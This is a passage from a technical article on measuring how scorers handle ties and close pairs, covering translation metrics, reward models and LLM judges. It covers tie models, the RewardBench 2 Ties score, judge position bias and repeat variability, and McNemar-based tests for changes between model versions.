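Deutsch later helped to develop an alternative that needs no threshold. Dilanni and Deutsch object that calibrated accuracy ignores the size of differences, so a small change in two similar human scores can count as much as a serious error. Their measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), compares the sizes directly. For every two translations of the same sentence, let x be the difference in metric scores and y the difference in human scores. PDP is the Pearson correlation of x and y over all sentences. Each pair enters once in each direction, so both averages are zero and the formula reduces to

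PDP = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²).

A pair that is nearly tied on both scales adds almost nothing to any of these sums. In the example above, the calibrated accuracy is 80% but PDP is only 0.19, mostly because the metric separates Y and Z by 0.34 in the wrong direction.

Dilanni and Deutsch tested both measures on English–German data from 2023, in which experts had annotated the translations three times. They assumed that human annotators judge translation better than any metric, so a good measure should rank the second and third rounds of annotation highest when the first round is the reference. PDP ranked them first and second, but calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth.

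Their experiment with perfect detectors shows a weakness in each measure. For each type of error in the 2024 English–German data, they built a scorer that detected every error of that type and ignored all others.

| Scorer | Errors found | Average penalty | Calibrated accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation only | 1,884 | 0.14 | 0.526 | 0.038 |
| Non-translations only | 39 | 25 | 0.431 | 0.459 |
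| XCOMET, a real metric | | | 0.530 | 0.443 |

Under calibrated accuracy, the punctuation detector nearly matches XCOMET, which ranked third of 26 metrics. Small punctuation penalties often decide which of two otherwise equal translations has the higher human score. The threshold applies only to the metric's scores, so these tiny differences in human scores still count in full. Under PDP, a scorer that identifies only 39 useless translations beats XCOMET, which ranked first. Dilanni and Deutsch acknowledge that PDP is sensitive to outliers and suggest clipping extreme scores. Evaluators who report both measures can see whether a scorer's rank comes from many trivial differences or a few huge ones.

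### Ties that are not transitive

At the chosen threshold of 0.11, V ties with X and X ties with Y, but V beats Y because their scores differ by 0.16. The tie relation is not transitive, so it can't divide the translations into groups of equals. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that pairwise significance tests have the same property.

When two scores count as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, ties are not transitive. Response X can tie with the winner, V, and also with Y, which V beats. This does no harm when the evaluator only counts correct pairs, but it causes trouble when a system has to choose one response. Rounding the scores to a grid makes ties transitive but treats close scores inconsistently. With a grid of 0.1, the scores 0.76 and 0.84 both round to 0.8, while 0.84 and 0.86 round to 0.8 and 0.9 even though they are closer together.

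A threshold also moves the sensitivity to noise instead of removing it. Without one, a pair changes when its margin crosses zero. With one, it changes when the margin crosses ε or −ε, so the density f at those two points replaces the density at zero:

changed pairs ≈ (f(ε) + f(−ε)) · s · √(2/π),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the margin. For the wide scorer of the earlier sections and a threshold of 0.5, the two densities are 0.352 and 0.130. Noise of 0.1 then changes the result for about 3.8% of pairs, compared with 1.9% without the threshold. The changes are milder, however. Almost all of them are between an ordering and a tie, since a full reversal would need an error of more than 1.

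To ignore differences that would not reappear in a rerun, the evaluator can set the threshold from the scorer's noise, without human labels. For example, if rerunning the scorer moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2 ≈ 0.042. A threshold of about twice that, 0.083, would treat two items with the same underlying score as tied 95% of the time. This threshold reflects the scorer's repeatability, so it may differ greatly from the one that best matches human ties.

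### Models that give a tie a probability

The fixed threshold treats a difference just below ε as a certain tie and one just above it as a certain win. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model replace this jump with a gradual change. Both use the strengths r from the first section, with d = rᵢ − rⱼ, and add one parameter for ties.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge perceives the difference with random error and reports a tie when the perceived difference is within a threshold η of zero. With θ = exp(η), which is at least 1,

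P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + θ·exp(rⱼ)),

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)·exp(rᵢ + rⱼ) / [(exp(rᵢ) + θ·exp(rⱼ)) · (θ·exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))].

The Davidson model, from 1970, gives a tie its own weight, proportional to the geometric mean of the two items' weights. With ν at least 0,

P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ) + ν·exp((rᵢ + rⱼ)/2)],

P(tie) = ν·exp((rᵢ + rⱼ)/2) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ) + ν·exp((rᵢ + rⱼ)/2)].

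Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible, at θ = 1 or ν = 0. For equal items, the chance of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) in the first model and ν/(2 + ν) in the second. Setting θ = 3 and ν = 2 makes both chances 50%, but they diverge as the difference between the items grows.

| Difference d | Chance of a tie, Rao–Kupper | Chance of a tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
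| 1 | 42% | 47% |
| 2 | 25% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% |

Davidson's model suits data in which people sometimes call clearly unequal items tied. It also leaves the Bradley–Terry odds unchanged among comparisons that produce a winner, so the better item wins 73% of them at d = 1. Under Rao–Kupper, the figure is 81% because weak perceived differences become ties, which makes the remaining choices more reliable.

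To apply either model to a scorer, an evaluator can set d to a constant times the score difference, then choose the constant and the tie parameter that make a set of human labels most probable. The fitted model also gives a threshold, the difference in strength above which a tie is no longer the most likely answer. In the example, the threshold is 0.85 for Rao–Kupper and 1.39 for Davidson. If equal items tie less than a third of the time, a tie is never the most likely answer in either model, which agrees with the coin-toss calculation above.

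### The Ties score in RewardBench 2

Some questions have several equally good answers, and a reward model should then score them alike without the evaluator having to define a tie. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* tests this with 102 prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Each prompt comes with several correct and several incorrect answers. The score is a weighted combination of two conditions:

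1. Every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.
2. The margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the difference between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers.

Under the strictest reading of the second condition, the margin runs from the lowest correct answer to the highest incorrect one. In symbols,

lowest correct − highest incorrect > highest correct − lowest correct.

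Two invented reward models illustrate the conditions on the rainbow prompt.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Blue | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Green | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Indigo | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Pink (incorrect) | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Both models meet the first condition. Model 1 fails the second, because its correct answers spread over 2.1 points and indigo is only 0.7 above pink. Model 2 meets it, with a spread of 0.6 and a margin of 1.5. During training, Model 1 would reward a language model more for switching from indigo to red than for switching from pink to indigo. *RewardBench 2* includes the second condition to favour reward models that reward correctness more strongly than they reward one particular correct answer over the others.

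Both sides of the second condition are differences between the same model's scores, so multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't affect the result, but a nonlinear transformation can change it. Passing Model 1's scores through the logistic function gives 0.9945 for red, 0.9569 for indigo and 0.9168 for pink. The margin is then 0.040 and the spread 0.038, so the model now passes even though its answers are in the same order. Comparisons between reward models with and without a final sigmoid therefore need care.

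Prompts with more correct answers are also harder to pass. If the correct answers' scores vary at random with the same normal distribution, their expected spread is about 1.1 standard deviations for two answers and 2.7 for seven. Coarse scores make passing easier. For example, if an LLM judge gives every correct answer 9 and every incorrect one 8, the spread is zero and the judge meets both conditions.

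In the published results, a high overall score did not guarantee a high Ties score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average over all six subsets, 84.1, but scored 81.2 on Ties. LMUnit, an LLM judge with an average of 80.5, had the highest Ties score among the leading models, 90.6. For reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the Ties score varied widely with training data. The best ones scored 62.4 after training on one preference dataset, 56.0 after training on another, and 87.6 after training on both.

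The Ties score was less closely related to how well a reward model picked the best of 16 responses than most other subset scores were. *RewardBench 2* attributes this to downstream tests that don't require the skill Ties measures. In such a test, choosing one correct answer over another can't affect the result.

### Whether close pairs have a reliable reference

The Ties subset has hand-checked labels for which answers are correct. Most preference datasets instead record one person's choice, which is close to random when the responses are nearly equal. If each annotator prefers the better response with probability p, two independent annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the table, p comes from the Bradley–Terry model.

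| Difference in strength | Annotator prefers the better response | Two annotators agree | Annotators needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 50.5% | about 270 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | about 43 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 11 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 3 |

A second or third label therefore does little to show which response is better in the closest pairs. The calculation assumes that all annotators share one idea of quality. If their tastes differ, more labels will show which response is more popular, but the annotators who preferred the other one will not have made a mistake.

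The repeated annotations from 2023 show how much even experts disagree. Dilanni and Deutsch report calibrated accuracy against the first round of 58.6% for the second round, 57.7% for the third, and 60.4% for the best metric. Reference ties made up at most about 41% of the pairs, because a calibrated metric scores at least as well as predicting ties everywhere, and the lowest metric scored 40.9%. Both human rounds scored well above that floor but still disagreed with the first round on about two pairs in five. These figures combine score differences of all sizes, so they don't isolate close pairs. They also include disagreements about whether two translations are tied, which are milder than reversals.

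The same annotations can produce a tie under one scoring rule and not under another. Deutsch and colleagues added up the penalties for each translation's errors, whereas the translation company Unbabel divides that sum by the translation's length. For English to Russian, switching to Unbabel's rule reduced the share of tied pairs from 44% to 37%. Pairs in which neither translation has errors are tied under both rules, and they made up 29% of all pairs. Nearly half of the other ties (about 7 of 15 percentage points) therefore depended on the formula.

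In 2017, WMT dealt with unreliable close pairs by testing metrics only on pairs with a large difference in human score. This makes the reference more trustworthy, but it removes the pairs on which good scorers are most likely to differ. An evaluator can instead keep all the pairs, group them by quality gap, and have other annotators relabel a sample of each group. A scorer's accuracy on each group can then be compared with how often the annotators agree there. For example, the GPT-5 judge in the first section reached 66.3% on pairs with a small quality gap. That would be poor if annotators agreed on 90% of those pairs, but good if they agreed on 60%.

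## Measuring an LLM judge on close pairs

When two responses are close in quality and an LLM judge only weakly prefers one, it often gives both the same score if it rates them separately. If it has to choose between them, it picks one, but it may pick the other when the evaluator reruns the comparison or swaps the order.

### How many ties each scale produces

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts on several scales. The ranges below span the three judges.

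| Scale | Chance that two random responses get the same score | Equivalent number of equally used levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

A scale's effective number of levels is 1 divided by the chance that two random responses get the same score. For example, a judge that used ten values equally often would produce ties 10% of the time and have ten effective levels. By this measure, the 0–100 scale has only seven to ten effective levels. The judges used at most 37 of its 101 values, and at least 75% of their scores were multiples of five.

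The finer scale also made it easier to find the best response, as rated by GPT-4. With scores from 0 to 100, the judges' top choice matched GPT-4's on 54 to 62% of prompts, compared with 48 to 51% for accept-or-reject and 36% for a random choice. Tau-b was still highest for accept-or-reject with two of the three judges, because ties shrink its denominator. Gondara and colleagues recommend tau-a, Somers' D or agreement on the top response when the goal is to find the best response.

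### What ties cost in best-of-four selection

In best-of-n selection, a system generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the source of the GPT-5 results in the first section, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate responses, three from one Llama model and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs.

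The study measures the result by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best possible picks − random picks),

where each term is an average reference quality. Suppose four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that ties all four picks at random, for an expected quality of 0.74, so its recovery on that prompt is zero.

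GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 18.9 to 23.3%. The correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 within prompts. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, so a judge could raise the overall correlation by giving low scores to every response to a hard prompt, which would not help it choose among those responses.

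In a sample of 500 prompts, the top score was tied 99% of the time, far more often than in Gondara and colleagues' data. The candidates in this sample came from closely related models, while Gondara and colleagues used candidates from many different models. The number of ties depends on how similar the candidates are as well as on the scoring scale.

The study's direct comparisons covered 7,000 pairs that GPT-5 had also scored separately.

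| | Separate scores | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy without ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with half credit for ties | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

These recovery figures are for a choice between two responses, so they can't be compared with the 21.0% for best-of-four. In 500 of the pairs, one response was deliberately bad, so both methods score higher than they would on similar responses.

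Coarse rounding does not explain the whole loss. Rounding GPT-5's scores to 20 levels left ties at about 65% and best-of-four recovery at 20.7%, but this test is weak because the scores already took only about 20 values. Better evidence comes from the main study, where GPT-5 correctly ordered only 67.6% of the pairs it did not tie. On a set of mathematics answers, only 37% of pairs tied, but recovery was still 32%.

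Direct comparison does not always improve the final choice. In a smaller test, judges compared all six pairs among four candidates. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% with these comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% and 79.8%, respectively. These samples are small, and GPT-5's results are so far above its 21.0% in the main study that the two tests are hard to compare. The results are still a good reason to test the full selection procedure before switching formats.

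### When scores and choices disagree

A judge may give one response the higher score and then choose the other as the winner. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for such contradictions in 10,800 pairs. It also counted a contradiction when the scores were equal but the judge chose a winner, or when the scores differed but the judge called a tie. Llama-3.1-70B contradicted itself on 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o on 28.0% when scoring from 1 to 5.

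These rates mix two problems. If the judge scores A above B and then chooses B, at least one of its answers is wrong. If it gives both responses a 4 and then chooses B, the scale may be too coarse to show a small preference. An evaluator should count these reversals and tie mismatches separately.

Wang and colleagues make the scores finer by averaging the possible values, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, that response scores 4.4. A second response with chances of 90% and 10% scores 4.1. A judge that returned only the most probable value would give both a 4. Combined with a 100-point scale, this method cut contradictions to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o. Breaking ties alone would reduce contradictions somewhat, since equal scores contradict any choice of winner.

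### Repeating the judgment

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often LLM judges change their choice. The study used 29 tasks, each with two good responses. Two judges compared each pair 50 times and scored each response 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score gap | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
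| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |

Here the flip rate is the share of the 50 comparisons that differ from the most common verdict. It can exceed 50% because a tie counts as a third verdict. Two runs disagree with each other more often than the flip rate. For example, with a flip rate of 20% and only two possible verdicts, they disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

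The order of the responses varied at random between comparisons, so the flips combine order effects with ordinary variation between runs. The median is low because many pairs were stable, while a minority changed often.

Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice creates winners where the scores show no meaningful difference. The evidence for this is mixed. The significance test compares the two models' scores over all 29 tasks, so preferences in opposite directions cancel. Repeated scores for one response had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 on one task would be three standard errors from zero, so at least some of the small preferences are probably real. A single pair of scores would rarely reveal them, because the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 0.85.

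A single comparison agreed with the majority of all 50 comparisons in 86.6% of cases on average, and a majority of 11 agreed with it 95% of the time. On the 15 least stable tasks, 15 comparisons were needed to reach 90% agreement, and even 50 were too few to reach 95%. This agreement measures stability rather than accuracy, because the majority may be wrong.

Temperature controls the randomness in a model's output. Lowering it to 0 reduced the mean flip rates to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeats at temperature 0 test whether a verdict is reproducible, but they give little information about how close the pair is, because a model with a 51% chance of choosing A at temperature 1 may choose A every time at temperature 0. Other changes to the setup can still reverse a reproducible verdict. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5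 of 20 cases.

Repeated scoring also breaks ties when the judge scores each response separately. In the best-of-four study, averaging five scores per response cut ties for the top score from 99% to 29% of the 500 prompts, but the share of correct picks rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Another version rescored the top two candidates only when their scores were within 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. It picked correctly on 51.0% of prompts, using 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

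The spread of repeated scores can also help decide which prompts need a better judge. The spread had a correlation of 0.26 with the gain from using the reference to choose. The margin between the top two scores had almost no correlation with that gain, mainly because the margin was nearly always zero.

### Swapping the order

A judge that favours the first response it reads will often repeat the same error in every run. To detect this, the evaluator has to show each pair in both orders.

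Gondara and colleagues use a simple model to separate the two effects. Let q be the judge's preference for response X over Y, and let b be its preference for whatever comes first. A positive verdict favours the first response. Then

verdict with X first = q + b,

verdict with X second = −q + b.

Half the difference between the verdicts is q, and half their sum is b. The judge changes its winner when |b| is larger than |q|, which happens on the closest pairs. If f is the density of q, then

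reversals ≈ 2·f(0)·|b|.

This is the earlier shift formula with a shift of 2|b|, because the swap takes the advantage from one response and gives it to the other. With the wide scorer's density of 0.242 and a bias of 0.2, about 9.7% of pairs would reverse.

Gondara and colleagues estimated each judge's position bias, b, on a scale from −2 to 2. It was −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the second response, and 0.89 for Nemotron-30B, which strongly favoured the first. The researchers also had each judge compare a response with itself, so any verdict except a tie had to come from position or noise. DeepSeek and Qwen returned a tie at least 95.8% of the time, but Nemotron did so only 42.3% of the time.

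Reversal rates vary widely between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs and found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), 55.4% of pairs changed winner across four judges. A judge that chose at random would reverse on 50% of pairs, and one that always chose the first response would reverse on all of them. A rate well above 50% therefore suggests position bias, while a lower rate could come from mild bias, random variation or both.

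Verdicts that reverse when the order is swapped carry little information. According to *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference on 60 to 69% of the pairs where swapping left the winner unchanged, but on only 47 to 51% of the pairs where swapping changed it. Dropping the reversed pairs would raise the measured accuracy, just as dropping ties does. It can also distort other results. In *Who Judges Matters*, keeping only consistent pairs roughly tripled the estimate of how much the judges' preferences depend on model family.

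A common alternative is to record a reversal as a tie. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with four small models that chose the more relevant of two search results. Ties made up 24 to 45% of the pairs and became more common as the human ratings got closer. The models were right on 85 to 93% of the remaining pairs. But nearly a third of the pairs that matched a best result with an irrelevant one also became ties, so a reversal does not prove that two items are equally good.

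The judge's stated probabilities do not reliably identify these pairs. On about 75% of the ties, the judge gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders, even though the two choices contradicted each other.

Wang and colleagues combine the two orders by adding the probabilities for each outcome. Suppose a judge gives X a 70% chance of winning, Y 20% and a tie 10%. After the swap, it gives X 40%, Y 50% and a tie 10%. The two verdicts contradict each other, but X wins with a total of 1.10 to Y's 0.70. Adding the probabilities raised exact agreement with the reference from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B. Exact agreement counts a tie as wrong when the reference has a winner, so breaking those ties at random would also have raised it. When the judge picks X in one order and Y in the other, both with probabilities near 1 as in Yu and colleagues'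 data, the totals are nearly tied.

### A test procedure

1. **Select pairs with a range of quality gaps.** The gap can come from detailed reference ratings or from repeated human labels. Include some pairs of identical responses as a control. Keep very easy pairs in a separate group, because they can hide poor results on the rest. Adding deliberately bad responses to the best-of-four data raised accuracy on untied pairs from 67.6% to 88.2%, although the judge had not improved.

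2. **Ask in both orders, the same number of times.** An unbalanced schedule can decide the result. Gondara and colleagues ran tournaments in which the response listed first always appeared first. Nemotron selected that response for 67.5% of the prompts with four candidates, when the rate without position bias would be 25%.

3. **Repeat each order.** Five runs per order at the temperature used in practice are a reasonable start. Add more where the verdicts are divided.

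4. **Allow ties and record them separately from flips.** The results for one pair might look like this:

| X shown first | Y shown first | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| X wins 5 of 5 | X wins 5 of 5 | Stable preference for X |
| X wins 5 of 5 | Y wins 5 of 5 | Preference for the first position |
| X wins 3 of 5 | X wins 2 of 5 | Little or no preference, with random variation |
| Tie 5 of 5 | Tie 5 of 5 | Judged equal |

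5. **Report the results for each range of quality gap.** Give the accuracy, the tie rate, the rate of reversals between orders and the flip rate within each order. State the rule for ties, and estimate the error by resampling whole prompts.

The tie option needs its own check, because instructions meant to remove a bias can make a judge call too many ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, told three judges to ignore citations and source labels. Stricter instructions stopped the judges from choosing worse responses that had citations. Some instructions also produced ties on pairs with a moderate quality gap, although two annotators had preferred the same response in 91 of the 100 main test pairs. Accuracy on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer stayed at 93% or more, so a test with only such pairs would have missed the problem. A tie is a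 reasonable verdict in another set of 100 pairs, where the annotators agreed on a better response only once.

### Whether close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that evaluators put too much weight on close pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, with Δ for the difference in strength and σ for the logistic function, the log-probabilities of the two outcomes differ by

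log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ.

Reversing a verdict therefore changes the log-likelihood of the data by the size of the score gap. For a gap of 0.02 the change is negligible, and under the model the two items are almost equally likely to win. For a gap of 3, the better item has a 95% chance of winning, so a reversal is strong evidence of an error.

Their simulation compares judges that agree with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs but make their errors at different gaps between the two items. Judges that err mostly on pairs that are far apart recover the true ranking much less accurately. The differences shrink as overall agreement rises.

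Brocai and Becker then tested six small judges on two sets of 200 school texts, one rated for readability and the other for essay quality. They had each judge compare pairs in both orders and built a ranking from its verdicts. The table shows results for four of the judges on the readability texts. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same text in both orders.

| Judge | Consistency, closest quarter | Consistency, farthest quarter | Correlation with human ranking |
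|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Across the 12 combinations of judge and text set, consistency on far pairs had a correlation of 0.897 with ranking quality. For close pairs the correlation was 0.245, which was not statistically significant. But with only 12 results, the true correlation for close pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the evidence that close pairs are unimportant is weaker than the evidence that far pairs are important.

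The ranking measure also gives more weight to far pairs. Brocai and Becker use Spearman's correlation, which depends on the squared differences between the items' ranks. In a ranking of 200 texts, swapping the first and last lowers the correlation by 0.06, while swapping two neighbours lowers it by 0.0000015. That weighting is sensible for sorting a large, varied set of texts.

Best-of-n selection uses only the top response, so swapping the two highest-ranked candidates changes which response is selected. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from judges that score responses against a rubric, using a fixed presentation order and a balanced one. The rankings were fairly similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.65 to 0.85, but the top response changed on 15 to 41% of prompts.

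When a judge chooses the worse of two responses, the loss is the quality gap Δ between them. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this happens with probability σ(−Δ), so the expected loss is Δ·σ(−Δ).

| Quality gap Δ | Chance of choosing the worse response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 |

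Misranking the closest pairs does little harm here too, because the responses are almost equally good. The largest losses come at a gap of about 1.3, where errors are still common and large enough to matter. Brocai and Becker's argument therefore holds for pairs of nearly equal quality, but not for every pair that is close compared with the spread of a whole dataset. The four candidates for one prompt may include no far pairs, and in the best-of-four study the judge lost 79% of the possible gain on such candidates.

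A judge can also give nearly equal scores to responses that differ more in quality. In the earlier example with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a judge that ties all four responses loses 0.16 in quality on average. Grouping pairs by reference gap instead of by the judge's margin makes these losses visible.

Brocai and Becker agree that close pairs matter more when the systems on a leaderboard perform similarly. Their evidence comes from small LLM judges ranking school texts, and they caution that it may not apply to chatbot answers.

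Ties may do less harm when filtering training data. Gondara and colleagues trained small language models on responses selected with each format. The formats' selections overlapped by only 2 to 15% on average, but no format reliably produced better models than another. Models trained on accept-or-reject selections did worse than those trained on 1–5 selections in all 12 comparisons, but the differences were too small to confirm because the experiment could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points in win rate.

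## Testing whether a reward model or judge has changed

An update to a reward model or LLM judge can change its scores, how it orders pairs, or its agreement with the reference. Doubling every score changes the margins but flips no pairs. If an update corrects 60 pairs out of 1,000 and misranks 60 that were previously correct, it flips 12% of the pairs but leaves the accuracy the same. An evaluator therefore needs three tests, each comparing the two versions on the same pairs.

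| Question | What to measure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Have the scores moved? | New margin minus old margin on each pair | Paired t-test or Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Have orderings moved? | Share of pairs that flip between versions | Comparison with the flip rate between repeat runs of one version |
| Has agreement with the reference moved? | Pairs that became right and pairs that became wrong | McNemar's test |

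### McNemar's test for a change in accuracy

Let b be the number of pairs that the update corrects and c the number that it spoils. Accuracy changes by (b − c)/N. If the update has no overall effect on accuracy, a pair that changes is equally likely to go either way, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c coin tosses. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures the departure from an even split:

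z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Pairs that stay right or stay wrong do not enter the formula.

With 16 pairs corrected and 5 spoiled, z is 11/√21 = 2.40, which gives a p-value of 0.016 under a normal approximation. The exact p-value is twice the chance of five or fewer heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin, or 0.027. Subtracting the chance of exactly five heads gives the mid-p value, 0.017.

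Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test gives a false positive in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a nominal rate of 5%, the normal approximation's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but was never above 5.4%. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5% and averaged 3.5%. The exact version's rate averaged only 2.0%, so it misses more real changes. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both the exact version and the continuity correction that some textbooks recommend. In one medical trial they reanalysed, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other, which gave an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of 0.035.

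A common compromise is to use the normal approximation when at least 20 items change and the mid-p value when fewer do. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* does this to compare text classifiers. The mid-p value can fall below 0.05 only if at least five pairs change, and if exactly five change, they must all change in the same direction.

The formula also extends to ties that receive half credit. Let d be the change in a pair's credit, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Then

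z = Σd / √Σd²,

which equals McNemar's z when every change is a whole point. Suppose 30 pairs go from tied to right, 12 from tied to wrong, 10 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. The sum of the changes is 15 − 6 + 10 − 8 = 11, the sum of their squares is 28.5, and z is 2.06. If several pairs share a prompt, the evaluator can add up d within each prompt and use the prompt totals in the same formula.

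### One update and three sample sizes

The wide scorer from the earlier sections has normally distributed margins with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Suppose an update adds a change D to each margin, where D is normally distributed with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.1 and is independent of the old margin.

The density of margins at zero, 0.242, gives a quick estimate of how many pairs flip. Averaged over all pairs, upward changes in the margin contribute 0.0698 and downward changes 0.0198. Multiplying each by 0.242 and by 1,000 pairs gives an estimated 16.9 pairs that become correct and 4.8 that become incorrect, so McNemar's z is 12.1/√21.7 = 2.6.

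This estimate treats the density as constant near zero, so it slightly overstates the number of corrected pairs. The table compares it with a calculation that uses the full normal distribution.

| | Constant density | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs corrected, of 1,000 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Pairs spoiled, of 1,000 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gain in accuracy | 1.21 points | 1.06 points |
| McNemar's z | 2.6 | 2.3 |
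| Pairs that give the margin test the same z | 27 | 22 |
| Pairs per set with two independent test sets, for 80% power | about 14,000 | about 18,000 |

The margin test divides the mean change by its standard error. With n pairs,

z = 0.05 / (0.1/√n) = 0.5·√n,

which is 2.6 at 27 pairs and 15.8 at 1,000.

A z of 2.3 is what the expected counts give, and the actual counts vary. With 1,000 pairs, McNemar's test would find this update significant only about two times in three. For 80% power, with q for the share of pairs that flip and g for the gain in accuracy, it needs

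N = (1.96·√q + 0.84·√(q − g²))² / g²,

or about 1,450 pairs. The margin test needs about 34.

If each version has its own test set, one set may happen to contain easier pairs, and this variation swamps a gain of one point. The required size of each set is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / g²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 84.1% and 85.2%. That comes to 18,000 pairs per set, about 12 times what McNemar's test needs with shared pairs.

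All these figures assume that the pairs are independent and that the change does not depend on the old margin. A real update may affect close pairs more than others, or affect only one kind of prompt, so a pilot run gives better estimates of q and g than the normal model does.

The advantage of the margin test grows as updates get smaller. If the mean and standard deviation of the change were both halved, the margin test would need the same number of pairs, but McNemar's test would need about twice as many.

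### Sign-test efficiency and a common confusion

A classical result describes how much information a test loses by keeping only signs. Take n differences with standard deviation σ, spread symmetrically around a small true value d, and let f(0) be their density at the centre. The share of positive differences is about 1/2 + f(0)·d, with a standard error of 1/(2√n), so the sign test has z ≈ 2f(0)·d·√n. The t-test has z = d·√n/σ. The square of the ratio is the efficiency of the sign test relative to the t-test:

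efficiency = 4σ²·f(0)².

For normal data, the sign test's efficiency relative to the t-test is 2/π, or about 0.64, so a t-test with 64 differences is about as powerful as a sign test with 100. For Laplace data, which have a sharp peak and long tails, the relative efficiency is 2, so the sign test needs half as many differences as the t-test.

This result is about tests of whether the median of one set of differences is zero. In the example, the differences are the changes in margin after the update, so the sign test counts how many margins rose, whether they were positive or negative. About 69% of them rise, and the sign test would need 46 pairs to do as well as the t-test does with 27.

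McNemar's test compares two accuracies, so it uses only the pairs whose margin changes sign. To first order, its efficiency relative to the margin test is f(0)·s²/E|D|, where f(0) is now the density of the old margins at zero, s is the standard deviation of the changes and E|D| is their mean absolute value. In the example, this relative efficiency is 0.242 × 0.01/0.0896 = 0.027, far below 2/π.

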